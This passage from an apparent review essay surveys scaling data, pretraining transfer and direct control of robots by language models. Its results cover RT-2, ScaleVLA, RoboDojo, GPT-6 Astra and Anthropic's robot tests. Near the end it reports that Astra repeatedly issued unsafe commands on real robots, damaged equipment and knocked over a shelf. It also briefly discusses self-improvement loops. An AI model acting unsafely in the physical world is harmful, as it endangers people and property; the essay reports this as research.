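| Chen and colleagues | Robot recordings | 250 to 5,000 | 35% to 67% | 25 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 | 30% to 71% | 32 points |
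| Dyna Robotics | Human video | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 20% to 53% | 11 points |

The tasks and scoring differ, so the close agreement between the first three rows is probably partly luck.

### Variety, repetition and precision

An extra hour of data can show a new kitchen or the same drawer opening again. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which a policy's success in new settings approximately followed a power law in the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. The experiments in the table do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. For example, the *EgoScale* video covers 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects, so the 20,000-hour collection is probably much more varied than a 1,000-hour sample. Still, the earlier finding fits the knowledge hypothesis, since repetitive recordings add little knowledge.

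Variety helps a robot cope with more situations, but it does not necessarily make its movements more exact. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied exactness in *The Curse of Precision*, published in July. A simulated arm learned to put a peg into a hole, and they varied the gap between the two from 10 mm down to 4 mm while keeping the learning algorithm the same. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

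log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the gap, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the tightest gap that the whole system could ever handle. For 50% success, m is 8.59, n is 7.62 and c is 2.35 mm. The published constants are consistent with one another if the logarithm is to base 2. On that reading, the arm needs about 430 demonstrations for a 10 mm gap, 1,900 for 5 mm and 7,300 for 4 mm. Extending the formula to 3 mm, beyond the range they tested, gives 1.9 million.

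The limit depended on the equipment and the demonstrations. Without a camera on the wrist, c rose to 3.85 mm, so no number of demonstrations would have been enough for a 3 mm gap. The original demonstrations came from a program that adjusted the peg's position several times before inserting it, and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5 mm gap. Xu and colleagues replaced it with one that inserted the peg directly. The new program succeeded only about half the time, but they kept only the successful attempts, and c fell to 1.27 mm. They think the direct movements were easier to learn because similar camera images no longer led to different actions.

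These experiments took place entirely in simulation, with one training run for each combination of gap and dataset size. They also show that more data can help little when the model is too small. On a task of rolling a ball to a target, success barely depended on the amount of data until Xu and colleagues enlarged the network.

### Learning from a robot's own attempts

Demonstrations rarely show how a robot can recover from its own mistakes. If a policy grips a cup slightly off-centre, it may reach a position that no operator recorded, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Reinforcement learning addresses this by adjusting the policy based on the results of its own attempts.

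Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a method of this kind, called RECAP. The robot tries a task and receives feedback on how it went, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network learns to estimate how well an attempt is going. An action counts as good if it leads to a better result than this network predicted. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and is set to produce good ones when the robot is working.

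The company tested RECAP on making espresso, folding varied laundry and assembling boxes. The robot's output more than doubled on some of the harder tasks, and failures fell by about half. *RL Token* (2026), a later paper from the company, starts reinforcement learning from a pretrained VLA and continues it while the robot operates.

With reinforcement learning, robots can learn from failures, which pure imitation has to leave out or risk copying. It still takes robot time and human help, so it does not remove the shortage of data. It also changes both the data and the learning method, so it is hard to tell which caused the improvement.

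### How much depends on the learning method?

All these curves agree with prediction 1, that ability rises with the amount of domain data. But the algorithm hypothesis also allows for rising curves, and few researchers have tested how much a better learning method improves a model trained on the same recordings.

Before scaling up E2EWAM, Zhao and colleagues took a small, untrained model and 245 hours of robot data, kept the amount of training constant, and changed what the model had to predict. When it learned to predict only movements, it succeeded in 2.09% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the lighting, camera angle and layout. When it also had to predict a compressed version of the next four video frames, success rose to 27.20%. Further refinements, mainly ones that stopped the model from concentrating on parts of the scene that never move, raised it to 36.90%.

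That is about as large an improvement as they later got from fifteen times as much data, although the first test was simulated and the second used real robots. The frames were already in the recordings, so the gain came from using them better. This is good evidence for the algorithm hypothesis, at least for small models that start with no other knowledge. A different training objective also helped in *LDA-1B* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a 10% gain from low-quality recordings that laboratories usually discard.

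In the *UniWAM* experiments, adding pretraining data helped more than changing how the vision-language model was trained. Chen and colleagues' starting version, which had no robot pretraining and a fixed vision-language model, averaged 43% on RoboTwin 2.0. Letting the vision-language model learn, and training it to describe movements in words, raised the average to 52%. Pretraining on the robot and human recordings then raised it to 71%, a gain about twice as large.

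Some methods that seem to need little data depend on knowledge from elsewhere. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a policy that adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of unstructured practice data. The policy had already learned about motion from video, so this result does not show that a policy without that knowledge could adapt from so little data.

Prediction 3, that new domain data will close the gap, has weaker support than prediction 1. More data has narrowed the gap, but LingBot-VLA still fails at most of its tasks after training on 20,000 hours of data, and DYNA-2 scores only 53% after a million hours of human video. The peg experiments suggest that more recordings of the same kind would never be enough for very precise work, and that robots need better sensors or clearer demonstrations.

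A more decisive experiment would test both the weakest and the strongest of Zhao and colleagues' training objectives at each of the five dataset sizes they used. If the weaker objective caught up at 3,000 hours, its main problem would have been a lack of data. If the stronger objective's lead kept growing, the choice of objective would matter more as companies collect more data.

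## How much does pretraining on text and images help a model that learns from robot data?

Zhao and colleagues compared training objectives on a network trained from scratch, but most robot policies start from a pretrained vision-language model. If that pretraining can substitute for demonstrations, a shortage of robot recordings limits these policies less than it appears to.

### What RT-2 gained from the web

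In an early test at Google DeepMind, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023, *RT-2*) took vision-language models with up to 55 billion weights and trained them to write out a robot's movements as text. Each action was eight whole numbers, such as "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". The first number determines whether the robot stops, and the others set how far the hand moves and turns and how far the gripper closes. The demonstrations were recorded over 17 months with 13 robots in an office kitchen.

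RT-2 and RT-1 learned from the same robot demonstrations, but only RT-2 was built on a vision-language model. On tasks from the training data, RT-2 did no better than RT-1, with both succeeding a little over 90% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. The gap was wider for commands that relied on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The best version of RT-2 averaged 60% on these commands, compared with 17% for RT-1.

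Brohan and colleagues also trained a 5-billion-weight version from scratch. It averaged 9% success in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 42% for the same network after web pretraining. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because a network that large is a poor choice for so little data. RT-1, with only 35 million weights, did much better than the version trained from scratch.

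However, RT-2 learned no new physical skills from the web. It could identify a strawberry and put it in the bowl where it belonged, but it had already learned to pick things up and put them down. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, and grasping objects by the handle. In one test it correctly moved to a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table. Brohan and colleagues blamed the narrow range of skills in the demonstrations. This is roughly what the knowledge hypothesis predicts, since captions and web pages contain a lot of information about strawberries but very little about how a pen rolls when a gripper pushes it.

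### Measuring pretraining in units of data

RT-2's scores don't show how many demonstrations the pretraining was worth. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, had already worked out a way to measure this for language models that learn to write Python, a programming language. They trained some models on Python alone and others on ordinary text first. They then asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to match the pretrained one. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and found that it followed

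D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python. D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that only encode words and their positions. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the measurements. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python:

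D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

So pretraining was equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues' graph shows about 1,000 for this model, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two here. Relative to the amount of Python, pretraining helps most when Python is scarce. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only half, to 215 million characters, and the ratio falls to about 72.

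The exponents also show that a larger model can make up for missing data. Ten times as many weights multiply D_T by 2.4, about the same effect as a hundred times as much Python, which multiplies it by 2.3. All the models had the same pretraining text available, so the larger ones gained more from it. That complicates the knowledge hypothesis, because a system's knowledge depends on its size as well as its training data.

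The formula holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce. With plenty of Python to fine-tune on, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if pretraining had set the weights in a form that was hard to change. Pretraining may also have a limit, however much data it uses. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines a "transfer gap" between two kinds of data, based on how much fine-tuning would achieve after unlimited pretraining. If the gap between web pages and robot control is large, no amount of extra web text would remove the need for robot data.

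### ScaleVLA: the same demonstrations, a much larger model

In November 2026, Yu, Liu and colleagues published *ScaleVLA*, the closest thing to this experiment in robotics. They built policies from vision-language models with 2, 8, 32 and 552 billion weights. They kept each model's weights fixed during training and connected the model to an action module that started from random weights. The action modules were trained on the same demonstrations and had the same design, except for an input layer adapted to each vision-language model. The vision-language model processed the camera images and the instruction once for each sequence of movements and wrote no text, so a larger model could not gain an advantage by reasoning step by step.

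The main test used two LIBERO task sets. Goal has ten short tasks that differ in what the robot must achieve, and Long has ten tasks with several stages each. Every policy trained for 5,000 steps.

| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2B | Goal, 32B | Goal, 552B | Long, 2B | Long, 32B | Long, 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 61.2% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 66.4% | 75.0% |
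| 25 | 85.2% | 90.4% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 83.8% | 86.8% |

The largest model also performed best in altered or unfamiliar settings. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects and surroundings, it averaged 45.1%, while no smaller model exceeded 31.3%. In RoboCasa's unfamiliar simulated kitchens, it succeeded 30.7% of the time after 30 demonstrations per task and 54.9% after 100. The best smaller models reached 25.6% and 45.6%.

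Yu and colleagues then had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it into a power strip. The 552-billion-weight policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the 2-billion-weight policy in 4. A third policy, which succeeded in 8, used the vision-language model from Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which is small but was trained on a lot of robot data. All the failures happened while the robot was inserting the plug. When the team moved the charger or the power strip further than in most of the demonstrations, the 552-billion-weight policy succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, the 2-billion-weight policy in 5 and the π0.5-based policy in 7.

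### Five demonstrations for one

On Goal, the largest model scored 87.8% with 10 demonstrations, slightly better than the smallest model, which scored 85.6% with five times as many (50).

The rate depends heavily on the models, task and number of demonstrations being compared. The smallest model gained almost nothing between 25 and 50 demonstrations, so a test that stopped at 25 would have given a rate of 2.5. On Long, interpolating between the tested amounts, the largest model's score with 5 demonstrations matches the smallest model's with about 15, and its score with 10 matches the smallest model's with about 33, so both rates are close to three. On Goal, the largest model's rate against the 32-billion-weight model is only about 1.8 at 10 demonstrations, and the two are level by 50. On Long with 50 demonstrations, an 8-billion-weight model scores 87.2%, slightly ahead of the largest.

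Training time also matters. When Yu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 5 but trained the smallest model for 40,000 steps instead of 5,000, its score on Goal rose from 39.4% to 69.6%. The largest model stayed at about 77% however long it trained, so the gap shrank from 38 points to about 8. Most of the original gap therefore reflected the small model's slower learning. On Long, a gap of about 21 points remained after 20,000 steps. Nobody has published the comparison of 10 demonstrations with 50 after longer training, and the five-to-one ratio may not hold there.

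On RoboCasa, by contrast, the largest model's lead over the best of the others grew from 5 points to 9 as the number of demonstrations increased. Every policy still failed often there, so there was plenty of room to improve, whereas scores on LIBERO's Goal tasks were approaching 100%. The lead on LIBERO may have shrunk partly because the highest scores had little room left to rise.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) gives a clearer example of a falling rate, from a cheap real robot. Cowling taught a small arm to put a green ball in a basket, using either π0.5 or ACT, a policy that learns its movements from scratch.

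| Demonstrations | π0.5, successes in 40 | ACT, successes in 40 | Demonstrations ACT would need to match π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 1 | about 41 |
| 25 | 28 | 11 | about 72 |
| 50 | 27 | 18 | about 69 |
| 100 | 30 | 37 | about 78 |

The exchange rates in the last column are interpolated from ACT's scores. They are 3.4 with 12 demonstrations, 1.4 with 50 and less than one with 100. This looks a lot like the pattern in Python, including the ossification, but Cowling tested only one task and trained for a fixed number of steps, and his results cannot establish that ACT was better with 100 demonstrations. He also froze π0.5's vision-language model, which may have limited π0.5's performance.

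Even this fivefold gain from model size is modest compared with the gain for Python. On Goal, a model 276 times as large helped as much as five times the fine-tuning data, while for Python, a model ten times as large helped as much as about a hundred times the data. The comparison is loose because success rates and prediction errors are different measures, but it suggests that English is much closer to Python than to gripper movements.

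### Was it the size of the model?

The only model in *ScaleVLA* with more than 32 billion weights differs from the others in more than size. It is a DeepSeek model, while the others are Qwen and Cosmos models, and it uses only some of its weights for each token. It also passed 568 tokens per observation to the action module in RoboCasa, while the others passed 212. If the extra tokens carry finer visual detail, they could help a robot line up a plug even without broader knowledge.

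Among the smaller models, size often made no difference. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model did worse than its 2-billion-parameter one on LIBERO-PRO (22.8% against 29.3%) and on RoboCasa with 100 demonstrations (43.3% against 45.2%). If size were the main cause, a sixteenfold increase should have helped.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much the same with nine vision-language models of about 2 to 31 billion weights. Starting from a pretrained model was far better than starting from scratch, but on two of three benchmarks, a model's skill at answering questions about pictures did not predict how well it controlled a robot. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, scored highest on SimplerEnv with 60.4%, while the largest scored 44.8%. On the third benchmark, Calvin, models that were better at answering questions also tended to control the robot better.

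What a model is pretrained on can matter as much as its size. π0 and π0.5 use the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, but Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on a wider mix of robot data, web data and descriptions of subtasks. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) found that π0.5 needed between a fifth and a half as many demonstrations as π0. On Long, π0.5 succeeded 63.5% of the time after 25 demonstrations in total across the ten tasks, while π0 reached 49.8% after 100. Better pretraining can therefore save a similar share of demonstrations even when the model is small. The charger trials are consistent with this, since π0.5's vision-language model came within one success of a model roughly 200 times its size.

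More pretraining data doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs, though. Chand and Villa Floran also tested three versions of NVIDIA's GR00T. NVIDIA had trained the two newer versions on more data, but the oldest, N1.5, needed fewer demonstrations than either of them on three of the four task sets.

There were also few charger trials. If the largest and smallest policies were equally good, a difference as big as 9 against 4 would still occur about 6% of the time. A difference of 9 against 8 could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the differences could also come from random variation in the starting weights.

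The *ScaleVLA* results count against the strict form of prediction 2, that a better general model helps little when domain data stays fixed. They count less against the looser view that broad knowledge is what matters, because the frozen model contributed only what it had learned before the robot training. A fair test of model size would use several models from one family, all trained on the same text and images, with at least one well above 32 billion weights.

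### Equal errors, unequal robots

After training on the charger task, the 2-billion-weight and 552-billion-weight policies predicted the operators' movements almost equally well, with average errors of 0.0095 and 0.0094 on recordings kept out of training. But one policy succeeded at the task 4 times in 10, and the other succeeded 9 times in 10.

This is likely because the error is averaged over the whole recording. A small mistake is harmless during most of the movements, which carry the charger through the air, but ruins the attempt during the few that push the plug into the socket. One policy can therefore be better at inserting the plug without having a much lower average error.

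*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a scaling law that the company Generalist found with more than 270,000 hours of data. Prediction error fell as a power law with more pretraining. Models with about a billion weights stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. The law covers only prediction error, which is a limitation because *ScaleVLA* shows that two policies with the same error can differ a lot in how often they succeed.

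Error is still useful in some comparisons. *EgoStudy* (2026) trained two types of model on different amounts of video of people. For both types, lower error went with higher success across the three amounts of data tested on tasks. Error may be a reasonable guide to whether more data has improved one design, but a poor guide to which of two designs is better.

### How robot training erodes what a model knew

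Yu and colleagues froze their vision-language models, but many developers let robot training change the models' weights. This can destroy some of the knowledge that made pretraining useful. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found that PaliGemma scored 53.8% on a standard test of questions about pictures, while two robot policies built from it, π0-FAST and π0.5, scored 9.9% and 8.2%.

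*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even steeper fall. Training on robot data alone cut a Qwen model's score from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a picture. Guessing on POPE's yes-or-no questions would score far above 0.04%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the score is weak evidence of how much it could still recognize. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the collapse.

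Language and robot skills can coexist in one network. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from π0.5's to isolate the changes that robot training had made, and split those changes into separate components. They then built a merged model:

merged weights = original weights + Σ aᵢ × componentᵢ

Each aᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of one component to keep. They chose these numbers so that the merged model would describe pictures and predict movements well. The merged model answered 48.7% of the questions correctly, and its success on three LIBERO task sets stayed within 3 points of π0.5's. When they averaged PaliGemma's weights with those of π0-FAST instead, the robot never succeeded.

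Much of the damage can come from the action expert, the part that produces movements, because it starts with random weights. Training adjusts both the expert and the vision-language model to reduce the expert's errors. At first the expert's output is close to random, so its errors are a poor guide to how the vision-language model should change.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence addressed this problem in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* by blocking the corrections, so that the action expert could read from the vision-language model but not alter it. The vision-language model still had to learn about robots, so they trained it separately to predict movements as a sequence of codes, much as it predicts words. They also kept training it on ordinary pictures and text. When the robot is working, only the action expert generates the movements,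 because producing them code by code is slow.

Without this protection, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level at clearing a table. It also tended to ignore instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish. Continued training on pictures and text helped most when the robot had to handle unfamiliar objects. Web data had also helped RT-2 in unfamiliar conditions, where the 55-billion-weight version averaged 52% after training on robot data alone and 63% when Brohan and colleagues mixed in the original web data.

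In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued that models forget because robot recordings look nothing like web text, so they described the movements in ordinary language. The model then needed only small changes to its weights. But small changes are not always enough. When Cowling adjusted less than a thousandth of π0.5's weights, with movements represented as numbers in the usual way, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

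Freezing the vision-language model completely prevents robot training from eroding its knowledge, but studies conflict on how well frozen models work. Driess and colleagues got a success rate of 0% with one, and argued that a model with no robot training does not represent what a robot needs. Zhang and colleagues found that freezing only the part that processes images cut PaliGemma's success on SimplerEnv from 55% to 13%. Yet frozen models worked well in *ScaleVLA*, possibly because Yu and colleagues attached a large action module, with 32 layers plus four to adapt the features, while Zhang and colleagues added less than 1% to the number of weights. The knowledge may be present in a frozen model but hard to extract.

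Earlier training also affects whether freezing works. Chand and Villa Floran found that freezing lowered the scores of π0 and π0.5 by 23 to 56 points, but changed those of the three recent GR00T models by at most 6. NVIDIA had kept GR00T's vision-language model largely frozen from the start, so its action module had already learned to work with fixed features. A poor score from a fine-tuned policy is therefore weak evidence that its pretraining provided little useful knowledge, since the policy may have lost that knowledge or never learned to use it.

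## Can a general-purpose language model control a robot without robot training?

Every policy in *ScaleVLA* needed an action module trained on demonstrations, however large its vision-language model was. In 2026, several teams left that module out and had a general-purpose language model choose the robot's movements instead.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules to define when a language model is controlling a robot as its policy. No learned policy may come between the language model and the robot, and nobody may fine-tune the model on robot data for the test. Most earlier systems broke the first rule, because the language model only picked the next step, such as grasping a cup, and a trained policy carried it out. The second rule does not exclude robot data that a developer included in the model's original training.

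### One control cycle

Zhang and colleagues tested language models on a simulated robot with two arms. Each episode starts with written instructions that describe the task, the robot's reach and the height of the table. The following cycle then repeats up to 100 times.

1. The model receives pictures from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, along with the position, tilt and opening of each gripper. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the pictures.
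2. The model names a target for one or both grippers, such as a point 0.8 metres up and 0.1 metres to the left, and adds a short note explaining the move.
3. Ordinary geometric software, with no learned parts, checks whether the arm can reach the target, works out the joint angles and moves the arm. If the target is out of reach, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. The model receives new pictures and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

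The model has no ready-made command for picking something up, so it has to approach, lower the gripper, close it and lift in separate steps, and detect if one fails. In one episode it closed the gripper on a pair of scissors and wrote that it would "lift a few millimetres first to confirm they are secure". The simulator alone determines whether the task succeeded.

A harness is the software that connects a language model to its surroundings in this way. The same model can score very differently with different harnesses, so the fairest comparisons keep the harness fixed.

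### GPT-6 Astra against 40 robot policies

In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, 50 times each. It succeeded in 22.48% of the 2,100 trials, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies then on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.88% of trials with the same harness, and DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model, succeeded in 1.92% in a shorter test of 420 trials, so the harness can't account for most of Astra's success.

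Astra's lead of three percentage points over DM0.5 is less certain than its lead over GPT-5.5. For every task, the language models received a written recipe that described the goal and the stages that earn partial credit, but not the movements. The robot policies had never received these recipes, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun them with the recipes, though the policies did have the advantage of training on robot data. GPT-5.5 had the same recipes as Astra and almost always failed, so the recipes alone cannot explain Astra's score, but they could account for its lead over DM0.5.

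Other systems have since passed Astra, including WALL-OSS-1.0-lite at 42% and, by Anthropic's account, Claude Fable 5.2 at 65%.

### Understanding the task and failing to do it

RoboDojo divides its tasks into five categories and averages them.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
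| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |

Astra ranks first only because of the open-ended instructions. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. If the 65% reported for Fable 5.2 is an average success rate, Fable 5.2 must have done better than Astra at precision, long tasks, or both, which are Astra's two worst categories. Otherwise, it would have needed to average more than 100% in the other three.

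Results differ even more between individual tasks. Astra succeeded in 60.0% of trials at push_T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, while the best robot policy succeeded in 0.7%. Astra completed an equation with the right blocks in 40% of trials, which none of the robot policies managed. But Astra succeeded in 2.0% of trials at building a tower, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block.

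In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's, but it never completed the task in 50 trials. The best policy succeeded in 90% of trials. Astra also never completed the tic-tac-toe task, although the game itself is trivial for a language model.

These failures may come from limited sensing and control rather than a lack of physical knowledge. The robot had no depth camera or sense of touch, and a list of target positions is a clumsy way to describe a continuous movement. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Astra some of the missing information in more than 2,000 trials with a harness called GPT-GEAR. On four difficult simulated tasks, an exact depth map raised success from 47.5% to 67.5%. On five tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting a plug, touch readings written out as numbers raised success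 from 14% to 50%. The same touch data shown as sensor images raised it only to 30%.

Better sensing therefore removes some of the failures, but many remain. The model also does better with numbers than with sensor images, as one would expect if it had read a lot about forces but seen few pictures from touch sensors.

### Does one demonstration help?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a single demonstration could give Astra any task knowledge it lacked, using 34 RoboDojo tasks with ten layouts each. Without a demonstration, Astra succeeded in 78 of 340 trials (22.9%). It succeeded in 61 (17.9%) when given a demonstration from another layout as images with the gripper positions, and in 44 (12.9%) when given a written description of the movements. The drop with images could be chance, but the larger drop with text probably was not. On the 15 tasks where Astra had always failed without a demonstration,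 demonstrations produced only 2 successes in 300 trials.

Zhou and colleagues found that Astra succeeded more often when given a demonstration. They designed LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of 36 simulated scenes in which the instructions are simple but the movements are awkward, such as turning a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening. Astra succeeded in 4 scenes without a demonstration and 18 with one. On a real two-armed robot, a demonstration of a similar task raised its success from 10 of 25 trials to 20 of 25. Astra placed a block every time, even without a demonstration. When it had to grasp a mango that was too long for the gripper and partly blocked by a peach, it always failed without a demonstration and succeeded in 3 of 5 trials with one.

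The form of the demonstration probably explains part of the disagreement. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, showing only the first and last frames cut success from 64% to 46%. Combining video frames, written steps and the recorded movements raised it to 86%. Zhang and colleagues did not combine all three. They also set Astra to reason less, and many of their tasks required precision that a demonstration from a different layout could not provide. Nobody has tried both kinds of demonstration on the same tasks.

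Astra scored 26.92% on RoboDojo in GPT-GEAR. Zhou and colleagues describe this performance as zero-shot, meaning without examples, but they gave the model combined demonstrations in their main benchmark tests, so the score is not a repeat of the 22.48% result.

When a demonstration helps, the gain is evidence that the model learns quickly, as expected under the algorithm hypothesis. One demonstration of pouring raised the robot's success from two of five trials to all five. In one of those five trials, it tipped two objects into a drawer at once, which nobody had demonstrated. But five trials per task is few, and a model with a lot of prior knowledge of pouring would have had less to learn.

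### Hands, legs and real robots

Two grippers above a table are fairly easy to control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robotics company Galbot (2026) tried Astra with several other robot bodies. It also compared Astra alone with a trained policy, π0.5, and with a hybrid in which Astra could accept or correct the policy's proposed movements.

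| Test (mostly simulated manipulation) | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten one-armed tasks | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Hands with fingers, ten tasks (partial credit) | 17% | 44% | 62% |
| RoboCasa365, simple tasks π0.5 had trained on | 28% | 52% | 52% |
| RoboCasa365, longer tasks π0.5 had trained on | 16% | 12% | 28% |
| RoboCasa365, longer tasks new to π0.5 | 56% | 4% | 36% |

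The policy was most useful where it had relevant training. It was nearly useless on new combinations of steps, and Astra did better without it. This reversal is large, though each RoboCasa365 row covers only 25 trials per system. In the RoboDojo hybrid, π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements, so Astra mostly detected when they were going wrong.

In one test of navigation through simulated buildings, Astra followed 92% of the route descriptions, compared with 72% for the best navigation policies. But it could barely turn an object between a robot's fingers. It kept a cylinder at the required angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 77% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

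Walking was also too hard for Astra, which had to produce 1,625 numbers describing a consistent whole-body motion for every half-second of movement. A trained controller converted those numbers into joint commands, but none of Astra's five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal. A trained motion generator using the same controller finished the course in about 13 seconds.

A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, can do more with a humanoid. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that the model succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes across ten tasks. The language model's share of this success depends on how much help it had with balance. Galbot got much better results from Astra when pretrained controllers handled the humanoid's body.

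On real hardware, performance is worse and sometimes dangerous. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 real-robot trials they kept, one was a complete success, and they caution that these trials are a selected sample. The 40% that Zhou and colleagues reported came from simpler tasks on a different robot, and Astra still knocked over a shelf.

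### What Anthropic's models could do

Anthropic's own tests from earlier in 2026 show how recent this ability is. In *Claude plays robotics*, published in July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several companies' models move a simulated arm directly on 40 LIBERO tasks. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5%, and several completed none. Newer models still tended to get further before failing, and were better at reaching the right object, touching it and gripping it.

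Berman and colleagues also let the models supervise a trained policy called MolmoAct. On familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models kept overruling it when it was right. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, only Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of trials.

Anthropic's Project Fetch tested a related skill, writing the software to operate a robot dog. The dog came with a controller for its legs. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees tried it, one with help from Claude and one without. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The model finished four of them, including connecting to the dog's camera, in under 10 minutes. The team with Claude had needed about 3 hours and the other team 6.

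Opus 4.7 could get the robot dog behind a beach ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to fetch it. Manuals and forums explain in detail how to connect to a camera, but they don't cover how a ball rolls off a robot's legs. Staff steering the dog by hand had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching where each nudge sent it and adjusting the next one. Their attempts to program the dog to do this had failed, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

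### Learning from attempts without changing the weights

Astra can make some of these adjustments during a task. Zhang and colleagues interfered with its controls in eight scenes where it had previously picked up the right object. When they reversed the sign of every coordinate, Astra still succeeded in four. In one of those runs, it noted on its fifth command that it had forward and backward the wrong way round, and it picked up the scissors on the nineteenth. When they shifted every movement by about 10 cm in a random direction, it succeeded in three. Stored knowledge is a poor guide under these changes, as it would be in a world simulated with the wrong gravity. However, the reversed limits in the command description gave Astra a clue, and no trained policy was tested with the same changes.

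*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), also from Galbot, measured learning over repeated attempts. Six models attempted 18 simulated RoboDojo tasks. After each attempt, the model received its score and the reason for any failure. It could revise a folder of notes, code and tools, which it carried into the next attempt, but its weights did not change. Each task ended at the first success or after 17 rounds.

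Astra solved 6 tasks in the first of these rounds and 15 by the end. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 in total, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra, solved one. Repeated attempts will produce some lucky successes, and the objects in this test started in the same place every time. So Li and colleagues ran a harder version with Astra on six tasks, changing the layout in every round. In rounds four to six, Astra succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts when it could use its history, 3 of 36 when it could not, and 5 of 36 when it had the history without the scores and failure reasons.

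They then froze the folders and tested each on five new layouts. Astra succeeded in 25 of 60 trials (42%). First attempts in the same experiment, before there was any history to use, succeeded in 4 of 72 (6%). The notes therefore contained something that carried over to new scenes, though the 60 trials are not fully independent because they came from only 12 folders.

Astra chose about 99% of its movements directly rather than through code, and consulted notes on what had worked, while the Claude models relied mostly on tools they had written. Opus 5.5 noted that tilting the gripper by 30 degrees let the arm reach the far half of a work area. General text is unlikely to contain that fact about that arm, so the models had to learn it from the simulator, which took only a few attempts. The experiment thus supports both sides of the dispute, because missing knowledge was holding the models back,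 but a good enough learner could acquire it from very little data.

Li and colleagues call the process physical recursive self-improvement, but it is much narrower than the self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reserves "recursive" for systems that also improve their method of improvement. That method stayed the same in Li and colleagues' work, and one success did not show that a model could repeat it reliably.

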